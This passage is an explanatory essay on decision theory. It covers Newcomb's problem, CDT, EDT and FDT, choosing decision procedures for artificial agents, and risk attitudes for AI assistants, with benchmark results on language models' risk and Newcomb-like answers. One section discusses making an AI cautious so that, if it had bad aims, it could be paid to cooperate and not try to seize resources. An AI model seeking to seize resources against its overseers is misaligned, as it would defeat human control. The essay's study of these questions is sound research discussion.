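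The reply is right that consequences alone can't show that one rule is better than another, because someone must first decide which outcomes to compare and from which point of view. But "only" is too strong. People can find a general principle convincing without thinking of a case, for example the principle that it is foolish to pay for something one could have kept for free. Clifton and DiGiovanni rely on such principles, which they accept because their "philosophical conscience can't deny them". They still need to explain why this conscience should be trusted about principles but not about cases, especially since people often discover what a principle commits them to by trying it on a case.

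The reply also doesn't protect every judgement about a case. Someone who says the trading agent shouldn't pay because the money buys nothing has given a reason about outcomes, which we can test in other cases. The same reason supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a one-boxer needs a different one. But someone who rejects a rule merely because it would leave them unsure whether their life's work does any good hasn't given a reason about outcomes. The rule may still be wrong, but they have shown only that they would dislike it being correct.

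An exchange in the comments on Clifton and DiGiovanni's post shows how hard it is to do without such judgements. Suppose someone has to advise a donor about a charity, and has three options:

- Give no advice.
- Recommend the charity.
- Recommend it only if a new report is favourable.

Waiting for the report has better effects than giving no advice, but the adviser can't compare the effects of recommending the charity with those of either. By a second, less important standard, giving no advice is best, recommending the charity is next, and waiting for the report is worst. If the adviser first excludes any option whose effects are worse than another's, and then uses the second standard to choose from what remains, they will exclude giving no advice and recommend the charity. Yet they have no reason to think that recommending the charity has better effects than giving no advice, and it is worse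 by the second standard. If the report hadn't been available, they would have given no advice.

A commenter said the adviser's choice didn't seem like one a rational agent would make. The reply was that Clifton and DiGiovanni had been thinking of situations in which the two standards don't conflict like this, and that it wasn't clear what the adviser could do that would be "less weird". The adviser breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the farmer did when the millet ran out. The commenter's complaint is about how well the choice serves the adviser's own two standards, so it is a judgement about winning as well as about a case.

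## Choosing a decision procedure for another agent

The adviser with two standards chose for a donor directly, but people can also choose for others indirectly, by giving them a method for making their own choices. Suppose a forager's child is about to start gathering food alone. As before, a good meal is worth +1, going hungry −1 and death −100. The parent knows that 3% of the mushrooms the child would judge safe are deadly. Eating one has an expected utility of 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−100) = −2.03, against −1 for going hungry, so the parent tells the child never to eat wild mushrooms. The parent knows that an expert would eat some of the mushrooms the child leaves behind, but has used expected utility to choose a rule the child can follow without calculating it.

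Philosophers distinguish a "criterion of rightness", the standard for whether a choice is rational, from a decision procedure, the method an agent runs to choose. Someone can accept CDT as the standard and still not want an agent to run it. Running the procedure may also have harmful effects, apart from those of the actions it selects. Soares and Fallenstein mention an artificial agent that might overheat and for which some actions take more computation than others. Its designer has to consider the heat from the computation as well as the results of the actions.

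A designer asks which procedure would have good results in an agent they built, while a chooser asks what to do now, when the contents of the boxes are already fixed. Anyone designing hitchhikers would make them pay the driver, but it doesn't follow that a hitchhiker who is already in the city should pay.

Some people think decision theory should tell a designer which decision procedure to give an agent. Greene compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents ways of choosing and a scientist who tests how well they work. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that would help people build powerful artificial systems, because such systems will meet situations that nobody has tested. They admit that no machine could run the ideal process they are looking for, but they think people who can't define the best decision in theory are probably not ready to build something that approximates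 it.

MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly looking for the best decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are standards for single acts, so it was odd to compare FDT with them as a rival. A defender of FDT can answer with a standard for acts that is based on procedures: an act is rational if it is what the agent would do under the procedure that yields the most when followed over a whole life. This standard is a rival to CDT, and it makes paying the driver rational. Causal theorists will reply that it assesses the procedure the hitchhiker was brought up with instead of his choice.

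Another argument is that a good way of deciding can't depend on whether a brain or a machine carries it out, any more than arithmetic can. That seems right, but the distinction remains, because it applies equally to the forager's child.

### The agent a causal theorist would build

The designer's question has no neutral answer either, because designers need a decision theory to answer it. Suppose a designer who follows CDT is building an agent to play Newcomb's game once, with the usual prizes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The designer wants the agent to win as much money as possible and can make it a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

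In one version, the predictor will examine the finished agent before deciding whether to fill the opaque box. The designer's choice therefore affects the prediction, and a CDT designer calculates the same averages as a player who follows EDT. A one-boxer averages $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000, so the designer builds a one-boxer.

In another version, the predictor studied the designer last week, forecast what kind of agent they would build, and filled the box or left it empty based on that forecast. Nothing the designer builds can change what is in the box, so a designer who follows CDT would here build a two-boxer, which gets $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. A designer who follows EDT would build a one-boxer in both versions, because building one is good evidence that the box is full.

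| What the predictor studied | Agent built under CDT | Its average winnings | Agent built under EDT | Its average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished agent | One-boxer | $990,000 | One-boxer | $990,000 |
| The designer, a week earlier | Two-boxer | $11,000 | One-boxer | $990,000 |

It isn't enough for the prediction to come after the agent is built. If the predictor waits until then but reads only an early draft of the code, the finished agent still has no influence, and a CDT designer builds a two-boxer. A designer may not know what the predictor will read. If *t* is the chance that it will be the finished agent, building a one-boxer gains

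*t* × $980,000 − $1,000

which is positive when *t* is above about 0.1%. Better still, by the designer's standard, is an agent that finds out how the predictor made the forecast, and takes one box only if its own construction influenced it.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the same thing happens when an agent redesigns itself. Their agent is about to be copied and will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If the agent misses this chance and gets another after the copying, CDT recommends against the change, because it would no longer affect the copy, even though the agent's goals are the same as before. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't start with CDT and rely on the agent to correct it.

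They also return to the trading agent and the researcher with the virus. This time the researcher has taken a copy of the agent's original code, and will use it to predict whether the agent would pay her $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can change itself so that it would refuse to pay. By CDT's reasoning, the change can't affect a prediction based on the old code. If the agent is certain that the researcher will release the virus anyway, the change would only replace a loss of $100 million with one of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the change.

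They would prefer an agent that makes the change because the researcher, working from the old code, would foresee it and give up. A causal theorist can reply that rewriting the present agent can't affect what the stolen code does, so the change would only be evidence of a good outcome and wouldn't help cause it. This is the dispute about Newcomb's problem again, with the designer in place of the player, but it is narrower. All sides would build an agent that one-boxes when the predictor is going to examine it, and they disagree only about predictions that the agent's construction can't influence.

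### Whose attitude to risk

So far the designer and the agent have both wanted only money. Often a designer builds an agent to act for someone else, and must decide whose aims and attitude to risk it should have. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) consider AI assistants that act with little supervision. They imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate goes there anyway, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that had only their utilities and credences couldn't work out what to do for either of them.

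Clatterbuck and colleagues use Thoma's classification of how someone acting for a client might treat risk. On the deferential view, that person should adopt the client's attitude to risk. On the permissive view, they may use any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the required view, there is a particular attitude they should use, whoever the client is.

These views lead to two kinds of design. A *proxy agent* acts on its user's behalf, as someone who answers their letters would, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to a good result, and its maker sets its attitude to risk or limits the range users can choose from. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare such tools to the menu of funds in a pension plan. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a worst loss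 of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a worst loss of 44%. Customers can choose between these portfolios, but they aren't offered one that is all shares or all bonds.

To choose between the two designs, Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Suppose an adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client's caution is a desire about chances, as Stefánsson and Bradley think, the client has lost something they valued, and an assistant should copy the caution. If the caution is only a strategy for getting money, as on Buchak's view, the client has lost nothing, and an assistant may use a better strategy.

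The connection is looser than this suggests. A person might regard caution as only a strategy and still object to anyone else choosing their strategies, and Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge in a note that respect for autonomy is a reason to defer on either view. Buchak has argued that people who choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know should take the most cautious reasonable attitude. That is a required view, although she treats risk attitudes as part of the means.

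Deferring can also be hard to define. A client may hate to see their savings fall in any year and also dread being poor in retirement. Safe investments ease the first worry but make the second worse, so an assistant that tries to defer must still decide which worry matters more. Some risks also fall on other people, which is why few people would want a self-driving car to copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the limit.

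Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested how current language models treat risk when they choose for different beneficiaries. They offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten tokens on average, and found the sure amount that each model treated as equal to the gamble. In this test a score of about 9.5 counts as neutral towards risk, and lower scores are more cautious. When choosing for a human or another AI, the models had to estimate what that beneficiary would prefer. Four of the nine show the range:

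| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for anyone else. That is a sensible guess about people, since 56–81% of participants were averse to risk in one well-known set of experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would want, though it might suit a tool. The test doesn't show how well any model would defer to a particular user, because it gave the models no information about one.

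Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are generally closer to neutral, and suggest that this is because they increasingly just calculate the average. Opus 5 is an exception. It is also less consistent than the other leading models. Its score moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while the scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't move at all. (A sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable, but the figures show the opposite.)

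Even the models that seem to calculate averages don't do so at all stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10, but would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid one worth $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% at the smaller stake to 24% at the larger. So testing an assistant with a small sum may tell someone little about how it would handle their life savings.

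### Caution as a safeguard

A maker might also give an agent an attitude to risk that suits neither its user nor the task, to protect everyone else. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill. If an artificial agent turned out to have bad aims, people might be able to pay it to cooperate rather than try to seize resources, but only if it was cautious enough to prefer a modest payment to a gamble on a vast fortune.

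Dhoot and colleagues use a utility function for this purpose, in which *x* is the agent's gain in dollars:

U(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

Gaining nothing has a utility of −1, and any gain, however large, has a utility below 0. An even chance of seizing any amount, with nothing if the attempt fails, therefore has an expected utility below 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. A guaranteed $70 has a utility of about −0.497, so the agent takes the $70. Even if it were 99% sure of success, it would take a guaranteed $461 instead. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want more than $500 million to give up an even chance of $1 billion.

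This design puts the caution into the utilities and still averages them in the ordinary way, so it doesn't need Buchak's rule. It also depends on the agent believing that people will pay. The same caution would serve the user very badly if the agent applied it to the user's money, because the agent would take a guaranteed $500 over a 99% chance of any sum, however large. A maker who wants both a safe agent and a good proxy has to give it different attitudes to its own resources and its user's.

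To instil the attitude, Dhoot and colleagues wrote first-person descriptions of a cautious character, including the formula. They gave a description to a copy of each of two Qwen and two Gemma models, then trained each original model to respond as its copy would, but without seeing the description. They also tested the models on tasks that differed from the usual menu of gambles, such as ones that replaced the probabilities with words like "likely". On these tasks the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46–57% for models trained directly on the menus. With Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

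The training was hard to confine to its target. In the Gemma models, caution spread strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about a user's money, where a user with ordinary attitudes would not want it. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every item that tested for the exact degree of caution. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

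### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Training may also affect how a model deals with a predictor or a copy of itself. In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a dataset of questions for testing language models on such problems. Some questions test skill and have a correct answer, such as asking what CDT recommends in a given case. Others ask for the model's own view where decision theorists disagree. They reported as an early result that more skilled models also tended to give the answers EDT favours.

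The current version, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test skill and 130 test attitudes. Random guessing gets 40% of the skill questions right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes sample Newcomb-like questions. One attitude question asks what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. In a skill question, Alice is about to play Newcomb's game with transparent boxes, and the model has to decide whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask.

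The skill questions have become too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, with Claude Opus 5 answering any that Fable 5 refused. The index leaves out the attitude questions. A model that can work out what every theory recommends still needs some other reason to favour one of them.

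There is less systematic evidence about which theory current models favour. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 forum post, describes an informal poll in which the major models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. They also chose to smoke in a standard puzzle where smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The post's author calls the poll an exploration and says that a proper study would ask each model thousands of times. A simple application of EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, so it fits the models' answers better. EDT also recommends taking one box, so a model's answer to Newcomb's problem alone can't show which of the two theories it favours.

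The link between skill and attitude also doesn't show that one-boxing is correct. Better reasoners may have found a good reason for it. But models also learn from what people write, and the post's author suggests that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online. The same texts could then teach a model both the skill and the opinion. The specialists who favour two boxes may likewise have picked up their opinion along with their skill. A model may also act differently as an agent from how it answers a quiz, as Mikaelson and colleagues caution about their own gambles.

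A developer could influence the attitude without mentioning decision theory, by choosing how to pair the model's attempts during training. Suppose ten attempts by the same model play the twin's dilemma against one another, with the prizes used earlier, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. If nine attempts cooperate and one defects, each cooperator averages about $889,000 and the defector gets $1,001,000. Defectors earn more in any mixed group, so training favours defection until every attempt defects and earns $1,000. If the developer keeps the same model and prizes but pairs each attempt with an exact duplicate that must make the same choice, cooperators earn $1,000,000 and defectors $1,000, so training favours cooperation.

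## Whether one decision theory is correct

Two developers can train copies of the same model, one to cooperate with its duplicates and the other to defect, and each can say that their copy learned to win. Anyone who asks which copy is rational assumes that there is an answer beyond how well each copy scores against its own opponents. People who call CDT, EDT or FDT the correct theory seem to make the same assumption.

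In the forum post *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel (2019) asks what it could mean to call one decision theory correct. He calls someone a realist if they think there are facts about what people should do or believe, and an anti-realist if they think there are none. An anti-realist can still prefer one choice to another, but doesn't think people who prefer the other have missed a fact. Garfinkel doesn't quite call himself a realist, though he says he usually reasons like one.

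### What the two sides disagree about

In the comments on his post, Garfinkel points out that one-boxers and two-boxers agree about what an agent would win under each way of comparing the choices. If there are no other facts, he can't see what they are arguing about. They might just have different feelings about the two choices, as people do about tennis and football, but they argue as if one side were mistaken. A fact about which choice is rational would be something they could be mistaken about.

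This explains why the debate looks like a real one, but it doesn't show that the fact exists. Garfinkel admits that the questions people are inclined to ask may have no answers. He criticizes people who deny that there are such facts but keep looking for the correct decision theory. He compares them to an atheist who eagerly follows a dispute about which god is the true one.

Garfinkel uses an argument of Parfit's to reject the idea that "should" simply means "would win by". A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain is offered a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of pleasure, plus a lollipop, in return for a year of equally strong torture. The expected pleasure cancels out the torture, so the lollipop makes the expected value of accepting positive. A follower of expected utility therefore says he should accept, while someone with a more cautious rule says he shouldn't.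 If "he should accept" means only that accepting has the higher expected value, the first person has stated a tautology and the second has made an arithmetic mistake, but neither of them understands the disagreement that way. If it means that a person who acts in a winning way would accept, it is too vague to settle the disagreement, because the man might win but will almost certainly lose.

Wei Dai, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that "tends to win" isn't well defined. If the universe has branches, the same policy can always win in some and always lose in others, so we need to weight the branches before we can say who wins overall. Dai thought the right weights might be a fact about rationality that nobody could discover by looking at who wins.

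### Realism without a single formula

A realist can deny that CDT, EDT or any other single formula is always right. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, thinks there are facts about which choices are rational, but that different quantities explain them on different occasions. He rejects EDT because he is sure that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He rejects CDT because of another game, in which the agent may take either an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes holding $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in whichever box it expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if it expects the agent to take the envelope. Under CDT, the expected contents of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, even though an agent who takes a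 box will probably find it empty.

Spencer also proves that no formula can give all his verdicts if it scores each option without regard to the others. His example is the game with the white and black buttons, in which the right hand earns an extra $5 but is easier to predict. He thinks a player may press the white button with the left hand. If the black button is removed, the right hand still earns $5 more wherever the money is, and only one other option remains. The game is then a version of Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer has to use the right hand. Pressing white with the left hand is therefore rational when there are four options but irrational when there are two. If each option's score ignored the others, an option with the highest score among the four would still have the highest score after the black button was removed. A one-boxer can reject the proof by denying that the player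 has to use the right hand in the two-option game. Spencer proposes that the quantity that matters on each occasion is the best one that can guide the agent on that occasion.

Other philosophers hope that the rival theories will agree once someone states them fully. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) develops an idea from Eells and Jeffrey. As an agent deliberates, each change in how likely they think they are to take one box is also news about that box's contents. The news changes how good the options look, which changes what the agent is likely to do. If the agent's beliefs and desires eventually contain all the news the act could bring, as they may by the end of deliberation, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. In Huttegger's models, the two theories agree more often than in earlier models and conflict only when agents expect not to be fully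 effective. But one-boxers have little reason to welcome this reconciliation, because it has EDT adopt CDT's recommendation.

Realists also have to explain how anybody could know these facts. Garfinkel finds an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street especially hard to answer. Street argues that natural selection shaped people's intuitions about what they should do but couldn't have selected intuitions for matching facts of this kind, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched. A realist might reply that natural selection favoured ways of choosing that worked. That gives some reason to reject a rule that recommends that students not study, but it helps much less with Newcomb's problem. CDT and EDT recommend the same act in nearly all the situations that affected our ancestors' survival, so natural selection can't have given anyone the ability to tell which is right. Spencer's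 method takes strong intuitions about unusual predictors at face value, so it depends on the kind of judgement that Street's argument puts in doubt.

### Claims and algorithms

Garfinkel thinks some of the confusion comes from writers on new theories such as FDT, who switch between criteria of rightness (claims about what is rational) and decision procedures (algorithms for making decisions). Someone who has chosen a precise measure can assess how well an algorithm performs, but they can't assess a claim about what is rational in this way.

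He gives an example in which the two differ. Suppose a perfect predictor is going to examine you, and beforehand you can have brain surgery that will make you take one box. CDT recommends the surgery. It also recommends taking both boxes when the time comes, which the surgery makes impossible, so you cannot follow CDT at every step. To a causal theorist, then, the fact that FDT earns more is a familiar point about algorithms, and it does not refute CDT's claim about which acts are rational.

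For a similar reason, Garfinkel gave research into the correct decision theory less than a 10% chance of helping to avert large accidents caused by AI systems. Followers of CDT and EDT agree on how a given machine will behave and what will result. Settling what the machine *should* do wouldn't change those predictions. He was somewhat more hopeful about comparing algorithms directly, but he expected the results to depend on which imaginary alternatives people compare.

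### Programming languages and chemistry

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* mainly argues that which decision theory is better depends on what "better" means. Once someone picks one of the post's eight readings of the word, the answer follows and there is nothing left to debate. People can still argue about decision theories as they argue about the best programming language, but not as they might about a factual question such as the structure of benzene. Similarly, computer scientists have several formal models of computation and use whichever suits the problem, without asking which is the true one.

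A commenter replied that chemistry once looked like this too. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists each had their own ways of thinking about materials, and it might have seemed that no scheme could be best for everything. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules, which gave them a much better scheme than any before it. Decision theory has already gained probability theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities and the ideas of game theory. The commenter took the present confusion and the pace of recent work as signs that more discoveries of this kind are coming.

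Another reader answered that the comparison holds only if people want decision theory for building useful agents or making predictions, and much of the debate has other aims. Some people argue, for instance, that we ought to cooperate with similar reasoners in other universes because EDT is right, and they don't seem to be treating EDT as just a handy abstraction. Experiments could also help decide between rival chemists, who predicted different results, but they can't favour CDT or EDT, because both theories give the same forecast of what everyone will win. Better concepts might still change the debate, for example by showing what "the same algorithm" means, but there would be no test that both sides already accept.

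A third commenter pointed out that theorists can prove when two models of computation are equivalent and when one is more powerful, and expected decision theories to fall into a similar partial order, with some "straight up better" than others. But the power of a model of computation has an agreed meaning, the range of problems it can solve, and nobody has found a counterpart for decision theories.

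The anti-realist post is a strong reply to anyone who calls their theory better and means that following it earns more. It is a weaker reply to a realist who accepts every comparison on the list and asks which of them should guide a choice. The post argues that this question is probably meaningless, and that anyone who disagrees needs to give evidence. Garfinkel's answer to this kind of argument is that anti-realism has a problem too, because if there are no facts about what anyone should believe, then it isn't a fact that anyone should believe anti-realism.

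This result is awkward but not contradictory, because a view can be true even if nobody has a duty to hold it. Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, replied to Garfinkel that he didn't expect anyone to give up learning from experience, but that if aliens found such learning foolish, nobody could name a neutral standard by which they were mistaken. He said the difference between realism and anti-realism matters only where the right answer doesn't already feel obvious. Most people find one answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they disagree about which one it is.

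### "If you want money, take one box"

Several readers thought that Garfinkel had misread ordinary advice. Advice such as "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" only describes a route. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distinguished the empirical claim that certain ways of reasoning work best for understanding the world from the claim that people should reason in those ways regardless of their goals. He thought few would defend the second claim.

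Garfinkel replied with a case in which the "if" doesn't make the advice purely factual. Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so anyone who wants protein should eat meat. Bob says they shouldn't, however much they want protein. If Alice can understand Bob as disagreeing with her conclusion, she must have meant more by it than that meat is the most effective source of protein. Ngo answered that Alice was taking ordinary goals for granted and Bob was objecting to that. Someone who says that a murderer should plan carefully isn't recommending murder, and will say so if challenged.

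Ngo is probably right about bakeries and murderers, but his account doesn't help with Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers both want money, and both would accept "if you want money, do what gets you the most money". They disagree about what "gets" means when a choice is evidence that the money is there but doesn't cause it to be there. Adding a goal to the advice makes it a plain fact only if people agree on which acts serve the goal.

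Another reply, by a commenter called ESRogs, fits the case better. It compares "should" to "north". In most places a compass points close enough to the geographic north pole, but in Greenland it clearly doesn't. "North" can mean either direction, and people can still give directions once they say which they mean. "Should" may also have several meanings. On this view, the act with the best effects and the act that would be the best news are like the two norths, and they differ in Newcomb's problem as the two norths do in Greenland. The comparison is good up to a point, but a traveller in Greenland can ask which pole they want to reach, whereas the agent in front of the boxes only wants money, and that doesn't settle which meaning of "should" to use.

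### Principles endorsed on reflection

If we can't choose between decision theories by their results, we may be able to choose using the principles that Clifton and DiGiovanni accept for other reasons. Their examples include Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. Different combinations of principles support different theories. Someone persuaded by the axioms for exact credences might use Occam's razor to set their starting credences and then adjust them to fit the evidence. If they also accept a few more principles, they will take "achieving my ends" to mean maximising expected utility by those credences. Winning can't then justify the principles, because they define what counts as winning.

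Clifton and DiGiovanni say that people can examine a decision theory without being realists about it. The same is true in ethics. People who doubt that there are moral facts, but find that they care only about their neighbours, can still think about whether they endorse that.

The disagreement over Newcomb's problem challenges this view. Suppose a one-boxer and a two-boxer have both thought their principles through and neither wants to change. If one of them is still mistaken, there must be a fact of the sort that realists believe in. If neither is mistaken, the anti-realist is right about this dispute.

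Even so, the view is a better description of how people change their minds than the comparison with programming languages. Savage gave up a preference because it conflicted with an axiom. A two-boxer who reads about Spencer's envelope may give up CDT without having lost any money to a predictor. When their principles don't settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement. They accept that someone who cares about everybody equally may then have no idea what to do, and they treat this as a reason to look for further principles.

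### Giving each theory a weight

A person who is moved by both kinds of reasoning may not want to choose between them. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed that an agent should maximise "decision value", which adds up three things:

Decision value of A = *c* × (expected utility of A under CDT) + *e* × (expected utility of A under EDT) + *s* × (symbolic utility of A)

The letters *c*, *e* and *s* are weights. Symbolic utility is the value an act has because of what it stands for, apart from what it causes or indicates. For example, someone may cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma partly because cooperating stands for being a cooperative person.

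Nozick saw that people's verdicts on Newcomb's problem shift with the amounts of money, and the formula gives a reason. Leave symbolic utility aside and let T be the sum in the open box. With a million at stake and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes is better by T under CDT, and taking one is better by $980,000 − T under EDT. One-boxing has the higher decision value when

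*e* × ($980,000 − T) > *c* × T

which means that *e*/*c* has to be above T/($980,000 − T).

| In the open box | Evidential weight needed for one-boxing, as a multiple of the causal weight |
|---|---|
| $0 | anything above 0 |
| $1,000 | about 0.001 |
| $100,000 | about 0.11 |
| $490,000 | 1 |
| $900,000 | 11.25 |
| $980,000 | no weight is enough |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who gives evidential reasoning even a five-hundredth of the weight of causal reasoning will take one box when the transparent box holds the usual $1,000. If it holds $900,000 instead, an agent who weights the two kinds of reasoning equally will take both boxes.

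Giving weight to both CDT and EDT matches many people's intuitions about the cases. But something other than CDT or EDT has to set the weights. Nozick took the weights to measure how much force each principle really has. A realist will want to know what makes one set of weights correct. An anti-realist can accept the formula more easily, as a description of how much a particular agent cares about each consideration.

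### Being unsure which theory is right

The weights could instead be credences. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that if people should take their uncertainty about decision theory into account, this affects the dispute between CDT and EDT. On the simplest version, an agent who is 60% confident in CDT and 40% in EDT multiplies CDT's expected utility for each option by 0.6 and EDT's by 0.4, then adds the results. If the guaranteed amount is $1,000, the agent takes one box when their credence in EDT is above about 0.1%. If it is $900,000, that credence must be above about 92%.

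MacAskill supports the idea with two cases, which are clearest if the predictor is never wrong. In the first, the open box holds a stick of gum, and the closed box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. In the second, the open box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds another million plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. In both cases, EDT recommends taking only the closed box and CDT recommends taking both. Most readers will probably want to take only the closed box in the first case, where taking both gains at most a stick of gum, and both boxes in the second.

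If an agent plays both games at once and hedges in this way, its choices are partly wrong according to both CDT and EDT. Nozick can say that hedging is simply the right thing to do. On MacAskill's account, it is the sensible response to not knowing which theory is right, even though the agent knows that neither CDT nor EDT recommends this combination of choices.

MacAskill also uses hedging to defend CDT against a well-known counterexample. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose that such a world is worth 1 to him and his own death −50, and that he thinks he has a 1% chance of being a psychopath, or 95% if he presses. CDT gives pressing a value of 0.49 and EDT gives it −47.45, while not pressing is worth 0. Most people think Paul shouldn't press, which seems to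 count against CDT. But someone who hedges will refuse to press unless they are about 99% sure of CDT, so people may think this because they are unsure about CDT, even if CDT is true.

MacAskill offers a similar explanation of why people think smoking is rational in the smoking puzzle. That explanation needs more favourable numbers, because hedging supports smoking only if the pleasure is large compared with the bad news about cancer, or if the smoker is very sure of CDT.

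*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) adds an argument about information. In its example, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 in which our descendants set out the correct decision theory, with proofs that convince everyone. The book costs $5, and the reader will forget its contents after choosing. If people should just do whatever the correct theory recommends, nobody should buy the book, because under either theory it is better to make the recommended choice without it and save the $5. But refusing to pay $5 seems reckless when lives depend on the choice.

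The example assumes there is a correct theory to discover. Garfinkel thinks a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about which theory is correct, though the philosopher Andrew Sepielli has argued that their attitudes might have a structure similar to uncertainty. An anti-realist could still buy the book to find out what would persuade them, but they couldn't say they were paying to avoid a mistake.

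### The evidentialist's wager

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually follow EDT, even one who thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds one dose of a life-saving cure, and the closed box holds ten if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. Taking only the closed box is better by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT. An agent who is only 1% confident in EDT would take both, since 0.01 × 8.8 is far less than 0.99 × 1.

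Suppose other people, perhaps in the distant future, will face similar choices and reason in similar ways. Taking one box is evidence that they will too. CDT ignores this, because the agent has no influence on them, but under EDT it raises the stakes. For an agent with 1% confidence in EDT, those stakes would have to reach 99 lives to favour taking one box. If the agent's choice raises the chance that each of the others takes one box by only one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives, and 1,025 such people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be far more, given how many people may live in the future. The wager doesn't affect a selfish agent, because it counts benefits to strangers. MacAskill and colleagues say the wager also works for someone unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT.

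The sum makes sense only if a life counts for as much under EDT as under CDT. Such comparisons are hard in ethics. Someone unsure whether it is wrong to kill one person to save five has no obvious way to compare what is at stake if only consequences matter with what is at stake if killing is forbidden. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is easier in decision theory, because CDT and EDT can use the same utilities and differ only in their probabilities. Their view is reasonable if a decision theory takes the agent's ends as given.

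A critic could object that a shared scale unfairly favors EDT. Population ethics has a similar problem. Suppose someone is unsure whether to care about total or average welfare, and sets the scale so that both views give a benefit the same value in a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, a benefit to everyone then counts a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view almost always determines the choice. Many philosophers take that as a reason not to set the scale this way.

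MacAskill and colleagues reply that the shared scale doesn't always favour EDT. Suppose an agent can take a closed box that may hold $20,000 for a good charity, or take both that box and an open one that holds $10,000 for the same charity. The agent's evil twin faces the same choice with half the sums, will choose the same way, and gives to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The twin leaves the stakes at $10,000 under CDT but reduces them from $9,600 to $4,800 under EDT. However, MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, so anyone who was uneasy about how easily the total view wins has reason to be uneasy here too.

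The wager also depends on assumptions about which other people exist. If most of the people whose choices are linked to the agent's tend to do the opposite, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and the agent should do so even if nearly certain of EDT. If the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of the agent, the stakes under EDT grow without limit as the agent considers larger regions. On at least one leading way of comparing infinite worlds, the agent should then follow EDT's recommendation given any credence in EDT above zero, even if 99.9999% sure of CDT. Some will see this as a reason to distrust adding up stakes.

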